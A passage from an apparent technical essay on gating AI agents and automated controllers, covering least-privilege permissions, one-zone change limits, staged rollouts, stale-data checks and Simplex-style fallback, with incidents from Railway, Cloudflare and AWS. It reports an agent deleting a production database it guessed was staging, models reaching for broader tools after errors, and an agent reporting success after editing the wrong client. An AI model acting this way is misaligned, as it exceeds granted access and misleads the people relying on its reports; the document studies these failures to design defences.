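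When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its action is weak evidence of what caused it, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The string did not show that the volume held production data, so a gate would have had to look it up to find out.

The founder and the provider disagree about which limits were available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that customers could restrict a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the token creation process made the broadest type the easiest to choose. A token restricted to the staging environment should have stopped the deletion.

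However, the agent's token was for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the production service, a token restricted to the production environment could still have deleted the production database. The token lacked a limit on operations that would have let it change domains and do nothing else. Abdelwahab mentions such detailed permissions only for outside applications that a user has authorized.

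Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API, began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's level of access clearer. It also recommends a newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target within a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

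### Tying permissions to the task

Security engineers call the general rule *least privilege*: a program should have only the access its job requires. For AI agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- which objects, recipients or amounts the agent may give the tool
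- how much data the tool returns
- how much authority the agent may pass to a sub-agent

A designer can't leave this to the agent's own judgment. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Every tool could do the job, but the narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Six models used a broader tool needlessly in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 was among the best, at under 10%, but it chose broad tools more often after errors. It chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also looked for more access after a failure. Newer models may choose better, but prompts asking for restraint gave only limited help once tools began to fail.

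Working out which permissions a task needs is harder. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can do this, using invented office tasks from six departments and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

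However, 23% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set a target of under 10%, which no version met. The 84.4% figure counts these wrongly removed permissions, so it overstates the benefit. Because the predictor reads a description of the task, an attacker who can alter that description can obtain more access.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes IntentCap, a system that reduces the trust placed in the model. A language model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the running environment, and a checker with fixed rules must approve them before any action takes effect. IntentCap blocked the violations in its tests without rejecting harmless actions. The two systems were tested differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. *Towards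 Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the authority a system estimates for a task can be too narrow or too broad. A gate therefore needs a quick way to grant a missing permission for one task and remove it afterward.

A list of permitted targets is harder to write than a list of forbidden ones, but it is safer when it is out of date. If someone creates a new database and forgets to update the list, the controller can touch that database only if the list is a forbidden one. Forbidden lists work best for the few things no task should touch, such as backups, logs and the gate's own settings.

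Designers can also forbid combinations of permissions. One of Noyan's rules stopped most departments' agents from both reading a database and sending web requests, because together these could leak data. When the predictor was working, the rules never triggered. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions and were blocked because their department held both. Applying the rules only when a task tries to use the second permission should avoid blocking most of these tasks, although Noyan didn't test this.

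### One zone at a time

Permissions determine which targets a controller may ever affect. A separate limit is needed on how many it may affect at once, because a bad change to every permitted server would still stop the service. Each zone of the server fleet handles 20 × 50 = 1,000 requests per second. If a bad change disables every server in *k* zones, the others must carry the load:

$$1{,}000\,(5-k) \ge 3{,}500, \qquad \text{so } k \le 1.5.$$

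Losing one zone leaves capacity for 4,000 requests per second, but losing two leaves only 3,000, and one request in seven goes unanswered. The gate should therefore allow changes in only one zone at a time.

Like the first check on removals, this calculation is weak because it uses only the current load. After the fleet loses a zone, load can pass 4,000 in 100 seconds, but new servers take up to 180 seconds to become available. So either something must reverse the bad change within 100 seconds, or the fleet needs more servers before the change begins. In the second case, the four remaining zones must supply the 88 servers that viability requires, so each zone needs 22 and the full fleet of five zones needs 110.

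With the ceiling of 120 servers, losing a zone leaves 96, which can handle 4,800 requests per second. Load may grow by 900, so when it is above 3,900, the gate should postpone any change that could disable a zone and can't be reversed quickly. AWS's *Static stability* also recommends having the spare capacity running before a zone fails, because ordering it afterward depends on another system that may be impaired.

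The floor of 88 servers protects the fleet from rising load, but not if the fleet also loses a zone. If the controller took all 12 of its permitted removals from one zone, losing another zone would leave 68 servers, which can handle only 3,400 requests per second. If it spread the removals evenly, 70 would remain, just enough for the current load. Removing servers to save money therefore uses the same margin that makes it safe to change a zone.

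To enforce the one-zone rule, the gate needs a record of unfinished changes:

```
reach = every object the action will affect
if reach includes an object that is not permitted:
    refuse
busy = zones that are down or have an unverified change
if busy and the zones in reach add up to more than one zone:
    wait
else:
    approve the action and mark its zone as busy
```

A zone stays busy until a check confirms that the change worked. All controllers must share the record of busy zones, because two controllers that each change one zone could otherwise disable two zones. ARBITER's cap on evictions similarly limits how many copies of a service one plan can disturb. Orders for new servers should skip the wait so that the baseline can replace a failed zone's capacity by adding servers in the other four.

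The rule assumes that zones fail independently. If each zone is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, two or more are down together about 0.1% of the time. If a shared fault also disables several zones 0.5% of the time, that figure rises to about 0.6%, even though each zone on its own looks almost as reliable as before.

Databases are a common source of shared faults. AWS's *Availability Zone independence* notes that most relational databases accept writes through only one primary server at a time, so requests in every zone may depend on the zone where that server runs. Changing several zones at once also removes their independence. AWS's *Implement change* says that avoiding such changes is one of the company's most important rules, because AWS assumes zones are independent when it calculates availability.

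### A small change that reached the whole network

At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions in one of its databases. Within half an hour, websites around the world were showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file listing the features that help its bot-detection software tell bots from people. Every five minutes, a program queried the database for this list. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search, so once the permissions changed, it also returned duplicates.

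The file normally listed about 60 features. Software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for up to 200. When the new file listed more, the newer version of the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. The main failure lasted until 14:30, when staff restored an earlier file, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so at first good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack. Every file, good or bad, went to the whole network, so the gradual rollout limited how much of the database changed at once but not how many machines the change could affect.

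On December 5, a second configuration change spread across the network in seconds, and 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare failed for about 25 minutes. At the time, Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent out configuration changes immediately. Cloudflare (2026) reports that most configuration changes now go out in stages. A system called Snapstone packages each change, releases it gradually, monitors network health, and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong.

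Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Its Workers service, which runs customers' programs, receives changes first in a copy that serves only free customers. Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The February 2026 outage shows that a staged system can still leave gaps. Tuber and Trumic explain that the faulty cleanup task was part of the same safety program and was meant to replace a risky manual process. They add that changes to address blocks still took effect across the network immediately.

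### Choosing the stages

The first stage should be large enough to reveal a fault and small enough that the fault does little harm. Suppose a change makes one request in 1,000 fail. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n},$$

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests. Each server in the fleet receives 35 requests per second, so one server is enough to reveal this fault in about 86 seconds, at a cost of about three failed requests. If some requests also fail for other reasons, the check has to compare changed and unchanged servers at the same time, and it needs more requests to tell them apart.

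A reasonable plan for the fleet is to change one server first, then the rest of its zone, then the other four zones one by one. With a ten-minute check after each stage, the change reaches the last zone after 50 minutes. Longer checks would catch slower faults, such as a program that gradually fills its memory, but would also delay urgent repairs. Cloudflare made its December change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, so it had reason to hurry. For urgent changes, a designer can shorten the checks but should keep the first stage, because even a two-minute trial on one server can catch a change that crashes the software immediately.

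Staging needs many similar targets. A company with only one production database can't try a deletion on 1% of it first.

### Two trials with AI agents

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested how the tools an agent uses affect its reliability and the damage it does to others. The agent had to configure an emulated network that already carried other customers' services. In one task, it changed a customer's connections among 25 sites. With raw shell commands, it failed in all six runs, each time completing about 85% of the connections before reaching its 40-step limit. With a typed request that separate software carried out and checked, it succeeded in all six runs and needed only three steps.

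No run damaged another customer's service, whichever tools the agent used. Bracciale and colleagues say this is because the network kept each customer's routes separate and agents in difficulty gave up instead of disrupting other services. A list of forbidden commands could not reduce this damage, since none occurred even without the list.

The damage rate was already zero, so the higher-level interface couldn't reduce it, and the trial can't show whether the interface would help on a less isolated network. Isolation is a plausible explanation for the lack of damage, but the researchers didn't test this by repeating the tasks without it. The samples were also small, with 4 to 20 runs per condition. Even 20 runs without damage are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true damage rate of about one run in seven.

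In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested typed actions in business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. They ran 25 scenarios twice, once with all the limits on and once with three of them off.

| Result | Limits on | Limits off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Changes to the wrong client's records | 0 | 2 |
| Requests across workspaces blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

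The last row is the same in both columns because the application kept each workspace's data separate, and the researchers left that protection on throughout. This separation couldn't prevent the two wrong changes because both were made within a permitted workspace. In one scenario, a user asked the model to set a new phone number for "John" when there were three clients of that name. The user had permission and the request was otherwise valid, but without the limits, the model picked the wrong client and reported success. With the limits on, the software returned the three names and asked the user to choose.

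A scope limit can confine an error to one workspace, but it can't determine which of several permitted targets the user meant. The check for ambiguous names triggered a request for clarification in only three of four cases. The limits also helped the agent complete tasks, partly because they returned specific errors, such as a missing email address, instead of a general failure message.

This evidence is weak because Sohail and Haider tested their own system once per scenario, in one application, with the older model GPT-4o-mini, and deliberately chose many difficult cases. Both wrong changes occurred in the unrestricted runs, but that would happen by chance about one time in four even if the limits had no effect.

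### Whether narrow scope only moves the risk

One might object that narrow scope only moves risk, either into many small permitted actions or into the systems that all the targets share.

The objection is right about small actions if nothing checks the results. A controller that may change one zone at a time can still damage all five, one after another, much as Cloudflare's cleanup task deleted address blocks. How much the limit helps depends on the check between stages. If each check catches a bad change with probability *d*, the average number of zones damaged is

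$$1 + (1-d) + (1-d)^2 + (1-d)^3 + (1-d)^4.$$

With *d* = 0, this is 5, and the one-zone rule only slows the damage. With *d* = 0.8, it is about 1.25, which is optimistic because a fault that the first check misses may escape later checks for the same reason. If every check misses the same fifth of faults and the first check catches the rest, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Narrow scope with a fairly good check therefore prevents most of the damage. A cumulative budget also helps, because it stops the controller after a set number of changes even if every check passes.

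Small permissions can combine across agents too. If one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders, together they can leak the records. A gate that checks only one agent's actions would miss this combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before agents go into service, so that designers can add approvals or redesign the permissions.

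Shared systems are the more serious problem, because one action on them can affect every zone. The gate can still apply the one-zone rule if it counts the zones that depend on a target instead of the zone where the target runs. A configuration service that all 100 servers read then counts as five zones, so the gate blocks a controller from changing it in one step. The operator can instead give each zone its own copy, which costs more to run, and update the copies one at a time.

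This method is only as reliable as the map of dependencies, and operators discover some dependencies only during an outage. In November 2025, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had also failed. Operators can find some of these dependencies earlier by deliberately switching off one zone when load is low enough for the other four to carry it, and watching what else stops working.

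## Deciding when observations are too old or too few to act on

The limits for the server fleet all depend on a load reading, which has so far been treated as current and complete. Real readings can arrive late, cover only some of the servers, or stay stuck at an old value. A gate therefore has to check the data before the action, and it needs a rule for what to do when the data are poor.

### Five checks on the data

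The gate should run these checks in order, because the later ones are of little use if the earlier ones fail. For example, comparing two sources is not useful if one reading is a minute older than the other.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure in the server fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How long ago did the measurement take place? | The newest load reading is three minutes old. |
| Coverage | Which sources are missing? | Only four of the five zones have reported. |
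| Plausible range | Could the value be true? | The reading is 9,000, but load never exceeds 6,000. |
| Agreement | Do independent sources match? | The servers report a load of 1,000, but the load balancer counts 3,500. |
| Expiry | Does a prediction made from the data still apply? | A forecast for the next minute is two minutes old. |

A reading starts aging when it is taken, so one that spends 40 seconds in a queue is already 40 seconds old when it reaches the gate. Each kind of data needs its own age limit because some quantities change faster than others. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) contrasts stock prices, which may need refreshing every few seconds or minutes, with a list of UN member states, which can last a year.

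The gate should enforce these limits itself, because language models are poor at detecting when their information is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which new evidence overturned an earlier belief, and the best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. The scenarios covered everyday topics, and newer models may do better, but ordinary code can compare dates without this kind of error.

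A range check catches impossible values but misses readings that are stuck at a plausible value or have hit a ceiling. For example, if the fleet measures load by counting the requests it serves, the count can't exceed 5,000, however many requests arrive. The gate should therefore treat a reading of 5,000 as "at least 5,000".

Comparing sources can catch both faults. On Lion Air Flight 610, the faulty sensor kept sending up-to-date readings, and the original software did not compare them with a second sensor's. If two sources disagree and there is no way to determine which is right, the gate should use the value that permits less action, which for removals is the higher load. Two readings collected by the same program count as one source, since a fault in that program would affect both.

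A forecast can't be more current than the data behind it. If a program recalculates its forecast every 15 seconds from a reading that stopped updating ten minutes ago, the latest forecast has a new timestamp but is based on data that is ten minutes old.

### How age tightens a limit

An age check doesn't have to be pass or fail. If the gate knows how fast load can rise, it can calculate how much extra margin an old reading needs. Suppose a reading of 3,500 requests per second is τ seconds old. Load may have risen by 5τ since then, and it may rise by another 900 before new servers can help. The number of servers *n* that must remain therefore satisfies

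$$50n \ge 3{,}500 + 5\tau + 900, \qquad \text{so } n \ge 88 + 0.1\tau.$$

| Age of the reading | Highest possible load now | Servers required | What the gate can allow with 100 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3,500 | 88 | Up to 12 removals |
| 60 s | 3,800 | 94 | Up to 6 removals |
| 120 s | 4,100 | 100 | No removals |
| 180 s | 4,400 | 106 | No removals, and the baseline must order 6 servers |
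| 320 s or more | 5,100 or more | 120 | No removals, and the baseline must order 20 servers |

Every ten seconds of delay adds one server to the requirement. After 320 seconds the requirement reaches the ceiling of 120 servers, and the reading is no more useful than no reading.

After 120 seconds, even keeping all 100 servers is unsafe. Many designs treat waiting as the safe choice when data are missing, but load can keep rising while the controller waits. Delay is itself an action, and it is safe only for a limited time. If *C* is the fleet's capacity, *L* the last load reading, *g* the fastest growth in load and *R* the recovery time, the safe waiting time after that reading is

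$$W = \frac{C - L}{g} - R = \frac{5{,}000 - 3{,}500}{5} - 180 = 120 \text{ seconds}.$$

Each server the controller removes shortens this time by ten seconds. The time is 60 seconds with 94 servers and zero with 88, so at 88 a single missed reading makes the baseline order two servers. That is safe, but a nuisance if readings often go missing. A designer who expects gaps of up to a minute can avoid these unnecessary orders by keeping six extra servers running.

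The gate can now choose between five responses:

| Response | When it suits the fleet |
|---|---|
| Act | The reading is complete and a few seconds old, and the order is within the limit. |
| Act smaller | The reading is older, so the gate allows fewer removals. |
| Gather more data | Sources disagree, and a new reading can arrive before the waiting time runs out. |
| Hold | No removal is safe, but some waiting time remains. |
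| Fall back | The waiting time has run out, so the baseline takes over and orders servers. |

In code, the age rule is short:

```
bound = min(6000, load + 5 * age + 900)
required = round_up(bound / 50)
if running + on_order < required:
    fall back, so that the baseline orders the difference
else if running - servers_to_remove < required:
    refuse
else:
    pass the action on to the other limits
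```

If the load figure combines several readings, `age` should be the age of the oldest. The clocks also have to agree. If a server's clock runs a minute fast, its readings look a minute fresher than they are, so the gate should reject any reading dated in the future.

### When some sources are silent

Suppose each of five zones normally reports 700 requests per second, and one stops reporting. If the gate adds up only the other four, it gets 2,800, calculates a floor of 74 servers and allows 26 removals, so the missing reading makes the fleet look safer. The gate could instead count the missing zone as fully busy, at 1,000 requests per second. The total would then be 3,800, the floor 94 servers and the limit 6 removals.

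However, the zone may not be reporting because it has failed, which would leave only 80 servers running. The most cautious rule is to count the zone's full load but none of its servers. Under that rule, the baseline would order 14 servers immediately.

The autoscaler in Kubernetes, which adds and removes copies of a program, uses a milder rule. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it compares the average reading with a target every 15 seconds and changes the number of copies in proportion. If some copies send no reading, it repeats the calculation with cautious estimates for them. It counts those copies as exactly at the target when it is about to remove copies, and as idle when it is about to add them.

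Suppose there are ten copies with a target of 50% processor use:

| Readings | Result without the silent copies | Average with guesses for the silent copies | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 report 25%, 2 are silent | Shrink to 5 | 30% | Shrink to 6 |
| 8 report 75%, 2 are silent | Grow to 15 | 60% | Grow to 12 |
| 5 report 75%, 5 are silent | Grow to 15 | 37.5% | No change |

In the last row, the guesses would turn an increase into a reduction. The autoscaler does nothing when the direction reverses. This stops it from swinging back and forth on thin evidence, but a program may get no new copies even when every copy that reports is overloaded. The rule limits the size of changes in both directions, whereas the server fleet needs limits only on removals. An operator whose program resembles the fleet should therefore set a separate rule that adds copies when reports are missing.

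When the autoscaler uses several metrics and can't fetch one of them, it skips any reduction based on the others but can still add copies. It also delays reductions by using the highest number of copies it has calculated in the past five minutes, so a brief dip in the readings doesn't remove any copies. The delay doesn't limit the size of a reduction, so if the readings stay wrongly low for longer than five minutes, the autoscaler can by default drop to the configured minimum in one step.

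### Holding the last command or sending none

Commands can go missing as well as readings. A motor or valve that receives no new command can repeat the last one or apply none. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared these two rules, called *hold* and *zero*. In the simplest case, the system has a deviation *x* from its target, which grows by a factor *a* at each step unless a command *u* corrects it:

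$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k.$$

With *a* = 1.2, an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% per step. Each command gets lost with probability ν.

If too many commands get lost, neither rule can keep the system stable. Each loss multiplies the squared deviation by *a*² under the zero rule. Even if every command that arrives removes the whole deviation, the average squared deviation changes by a factor of ν*a*² per step. It shrinks only if

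$$\nu < \frac{1}{a^2} = \frac{1}{1.44} \approx 0.694.$$

The hold rule has the same threshold in this one-variable case, but below it the two rules can perform very differently. If large commands carry no penalty, the best command under the zero rule is −1.2 times the deviation. Starting from a deviation of 1, this command brings the next deviation to 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If the next two commands are lost, the zero rule leaves the deviation at 0, while repeating the last command would push it to −1.2 and then −2.64. A controller designed for the hold rule must use gentler commands to limit this overshoot, so it corrects more slowly. When half of all commands are lost, Schenato's formulas give an average total squared deviation of about 3.6 with the zero rule and 8.2 with the hold rule.

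Holding the last command can work better than applying zero when large commands are heavily penalized and few commands get lost. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the last one is a good guess at the next. Close to the critical loss rate, the zero rule works better again because long runs of lost commands become common. Schenato concludes that neither rule is better in general, even for a system with one variable.

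Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025), in *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, multiply the last command by a factor between 0 and 1 each time a packet is lost. A factor of 0 sets the command to zero (the zero rule), and a factor of 1 repeats it unchanged (the hold rule). With a factor of 0.5, the command shrinks to an eighth after three losses in a row. Their method also allows for losses that come in bursts, as they do on many wireless links. In simulations of a remotely controlled pendulum, it outperformed the zero rule.

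Before applying any of this, a designer has to know whether a command describes a setting or a change. Repeating "keep the valve 40% open" changes nothing, but repeating "remove two servers" at every decision would remove 16 servers in two minutes. To keep the number of servers in the fleet constant, the controller sends no command, which is safe only until the waiting time runs out.

### How many measurements can go missing

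Controllers often fill gaps between measurements with estimates. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for this, uses a model to predict the system's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If a measurement is missing, the filter can only predict, and its error may grow.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that such estimates can fail abruptly. Let λ be the probability that a measurement arrives and α the factor by which the fastest-growing error multiplies at each step without one. A missing measurement multiplies the squared error by α², so the average can stay finite only if

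$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha^2 < 1, \qquad \text{or } \lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

For α = 1.25, this *critical arrival rate* is 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36. In simulations of this system, the error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived but not when 40% did. The formula is exact for systems with one variable and for some others. For the rest, it gives only a lower bound on the critical rate.

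Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later extended the analysis to measurements that go missing in bursts. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, also built on the earlier work, studying systems whose threshold is worse than the simple formula gives because regular sampling interacts badly with their repeating motion. They proved that slightly random measurement times, which are easy for a designer to introduce, remove this problem, so the threshold again depends only on the fastest-growing error.

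The server fleet has no critical rate of this kind, because uncertainty about its load grows by a fixed amount each second instead of multiplying, and every new reading removes it. But a finite average error can still be too large for safety, so the length of the gaps matters more than the share of readings that arrive. If half of the 15-second readings go missing at random, about one successful reading in 256 will be followed by eight missing ones. This happens roughly 11 times a day and uses up the full two-minute waiting time each time. A monitoring system that fails in bursts could lose far fewer readings overall and still produce longer gaps.

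### When two states look alike

More readings don't always help. Suppose one of five zones has just stopped reporting. Either its monitoring has failed and all 100 servers are running, or the zone itself has failed and only 80 are. Until the load balancer redirects the zone's traffic, the other four zones may report almost the same numbers in both cases. Removing six servers would be viable in the first case but not in the second.

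Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a limit on how well any gate can handle such a case. It uses three quantities:

- α is the risk of wrong admission, here the chance that the gate allows the removal when the zone has failed.
- β is the lost usefulness, here the chance that the gate refuses the removal when only the monitoring has failed.
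- δ measures how different the two states look. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of anything the gate could observe.

δ ranges from 0, where the two states look identical, to 1, where the gate can always distinguish them. With δ = 0.1 and both states equally likely, the best possible test is right only 55% of the time.

The proof is short. The gate allows the removal with probability at most α when the zone has failed. Its decision depends only on what it observes, plus any random choice of its own, so changing the state can change that probability by at most δ. It therefore allows the removal with probability at most α + δ when only the monitoring has failed. But that probability is also 1 − β, which gives

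$$1 - \beta \le \alpha + \delta, \qquad \text{or } \alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the designer accepts a 1% risk of wrong admission. Then β is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the gate must refuse at least 89% of safe removals. A better algorithm or a more capable model can't avoid this, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

Additional readings help only if they raise δ. Wan and colleagues show that for a common type of measurement, with independent Gaussian noise, their upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If that limit is 0.1 for one reading, it is about 0.28 for eight, the most the fleet could collect in two minutes. Lost usefulness would still be at least 71%. Reaching δ = 0.9 would take at least 81 readings, or about 20 minutes. A different kind of measurement, such as a test request sent directly to the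 silent zone, would be faster.

A system with poor data can still be safe despite the bound. Wan and colleagues describe three ways for a gate to proceed without deliberately accepting a risk. It can rule out the dangerous state in advance, as the fleet does by using the maximum growth rate to exclude impossibly high loads. It can take an action that is viable in both states, such as ordering more servers. If no proposed action is viable in both, it can switch to the fallback. In practice, designers rarely know δ, so the theorem is more useful as a warning than for setting a limit. It also covers only one decision, and a controller that keeps retrying refused proposals can raise the risk further.

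### SOL, an early complete design

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) combined many of these checks in a working system for using machine learning in the small programs that manage each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. These programs often have to wait while the server does more urgent work, so their data and predictions can go stale even when the model has no fault.

SOL splits each program into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, discards invalid readings, learns and makes predictions. The actuation loop changes the server's settings and can still act if the model loop stalls.

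In SOL, every prediction has an expiry time. If there are too few valid data or the model has recently been inaccurate, SOL sends a cautious *default prediction* instead. Default predictions also expire, because they depend on recent data. If no valid prediction arrives in time, the actuation loop takes a safe action chosen in advance. The loop also monitors the results and can stop the learned behavior if customers' programs perform worse.

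The timeout depends on how quickly waiting does harm. One program raises processor speed when a customer's work would benefit. A few seconds at the wrong speed only waste power, so it waits up to 5 seconds for a prediction before returning to normal speed. Another lends out idle processor cores, which their owners may suddenly need, so it waits only 100 milliseconds before giving them all back. A third decides which data to keep in fast memory, and it can leave the data in place until another check finds too many slow accesses.

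Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards by causing faults deliberately:

| Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model always chooses the highest speed | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds as work ends | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |
| 5% of speed-program readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss of performance |

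The largest difference comes from a broken model, so it shows the value of checking a model's accuracy, while the 30-second test measures protection against stale predictions. The program that lends out cores also discarded readings taken when customers were using every core, because those readings can't show how many more cores the customers needed. Without this rule, the program lent out too many cores, and the slowest responses in customers' programs took up to 40% longer.

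The researchers tested SOL on a single server, with faults they chose. The tests show that SOL's safeguards work against the faults they were built for, but don't measure how often other faults occur in a large cloud. The design also depends on developers choosing sensible expiry times and safe actions for each program.

Newer systems apply similar ideas to controllers that nobody has fully vetted. *HELIOS* (2026) places a guardrail around programs that were developed with a language model and decide where to run cloud services. If a program crashes, the guardrail treats this as "no proposal" and the control loop continues. It also limits moves to about 5% of services per step. Other recent work addresses the delay while a language model produces its answer, during which an approved action can become unsafe.

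### When data expire between the check and the action

The October 2025 AWS outage shows how a correct freshness check can become useless before the action. One program regularly wrote plans that linked the address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, to working machines. Three independent copies of a second program applied these plans. AWS reports that one copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force but then had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the first program produced many newer plans, and another copy applied the newest and began cleaning up old ones.

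The cleanup correctly identified the delayed copy's plan as many generations out of date and deleted it, even though the plan had just taken effect. Checking whether the plan was in use would have shown that deleting it was unsafe. The automation couldn't repair the damage, and staff needed more than two and a half hours to restore all the address records.

AWS turned off this automation worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a velocity control, which caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove. This control addresses the later health-check failures, which arose because AWS's systems put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. It would not have stopped the old address plan, because a single update did the damage.

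The remedy for an outdated check is to test the condition in the same operation that makes the change. For the fleet, the order would be "remove six servers only if at least 94 will remain". Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several such conditions for tasks that AI agents might do, such as deleting files or changing access rights. They ran scripted actions on a database and made other changes between the check and the write.

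| Condition | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| A separate check just before the write | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The safety condition still holds | 0% | 0% |

A separate check was no better than no check. Blocking an action after any change to the record was safe but caused many false refusals, because most of the harmless changes, such as an added audit note, also altered the record. Testing the safety condition itself avoided these false refusals. However, this test protects only against dangers that the designer has written down, and it missed all five additional hazards that the written conditions didn't cover.

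The gate also has to store the version number of the record the agent saw, rather than rely on the agent to supply it. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the agent's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number matched the changed record, so the check passed. There were no unsafe writes when the software running the agent kept the number.

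Some checks are too slow to run at the moment of the write, for example when a language model reviews each action. The approval then needs its own expiry time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate it as

$$\text{safe waiting time} \approx \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{average size of recent changes per step}}.$$

A rule that rejects approvals older than the estimated waiting time was tested in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. With a delay of eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong by the time of use. The rule reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement could come from approving fewer actions, though in the sensor network the rule reached 0% without lowering average performance. The approvals came from fixed rules, so the test measured only the effect of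 delay, not the mistakes a language model might make.

This estimate assumes the near future will resemble the recent past, and Shraga and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, not a guarantee. In the server fleet, load can rise by 600 requests per second before the 100 servers become too few. If load has recently been rising by 1 request per second every second, the formula gives ten minutes, but at the maximum growth rate the servers would become too few after two minutes. A designer who knows the maximum growth rate should use it, and use the estimate only when the maximum is unknown.

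Decisions that take effect much later need more than an expiry time. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) proposes that an agent record what each decision depends on, so that software can send it relevant updates until the decision can no longer change. The agent then checks the decision again as each change takes effect. The method worked in controlled tests, but only for dependencies the agent had recorded, and it has not been tested on real agents' decisions.

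The gate should record the age of the data behind each approval. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) recommends storing this age with each plan and treating a missing entry as a fault. The paper proposes a design without measurements, but the extra field adds little overhead. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell whether a harmful action passed because the limit was too loose or because the data was too old.

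## Handing control to a vetted baseline

When an action looks unsafe or the data are too poor to judge it, the gate can hand control to the baseline. This works only if the gate switches while the baseline can still keep the system safe. Even then, the baseline's response can do harm if it doesn't fit the situation.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this handover is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller that need not be trusted normally runs the system. A safe controller, often simple enough to verify, can take over and may do little more than stop the system. A monitor selects which one is in control. In a guarded loop, these parts are the controller, the baseline and the part of the gate that triggers the fallback.

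The monitor relies on the *recoverable region*, which Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, define as the set of states from which the baseline can guarantee safety. Call this region *R*. If *x* is the current state, *a* the proposed action and *w* any disturbance that could occur before the next decision, the action may go ahead only if

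$$f(x, a, w) \in R \quad \text{for every possible } w,$$

where *f* gives the state at the next decision. Otherwise the baseline takes over immediately, while the system is still inside *R*. Every action that passes leaves the system in *R*, and the baseline keeps it there, so a system that starts in *R* stays safe whatever the controller proposes.

In the server fleet, an order takes up to 165 seconds to become a running server, and load can rise by 825 requests per second in that time. With *n* servers running and a load of *L*, the fleet is therefore in *R* if 50*n* ≥ *L* + 825. The next decision is 15 seconds away, and load can rise by another 75 before then. If the controller wants to remove *r* servers, the condition becomes

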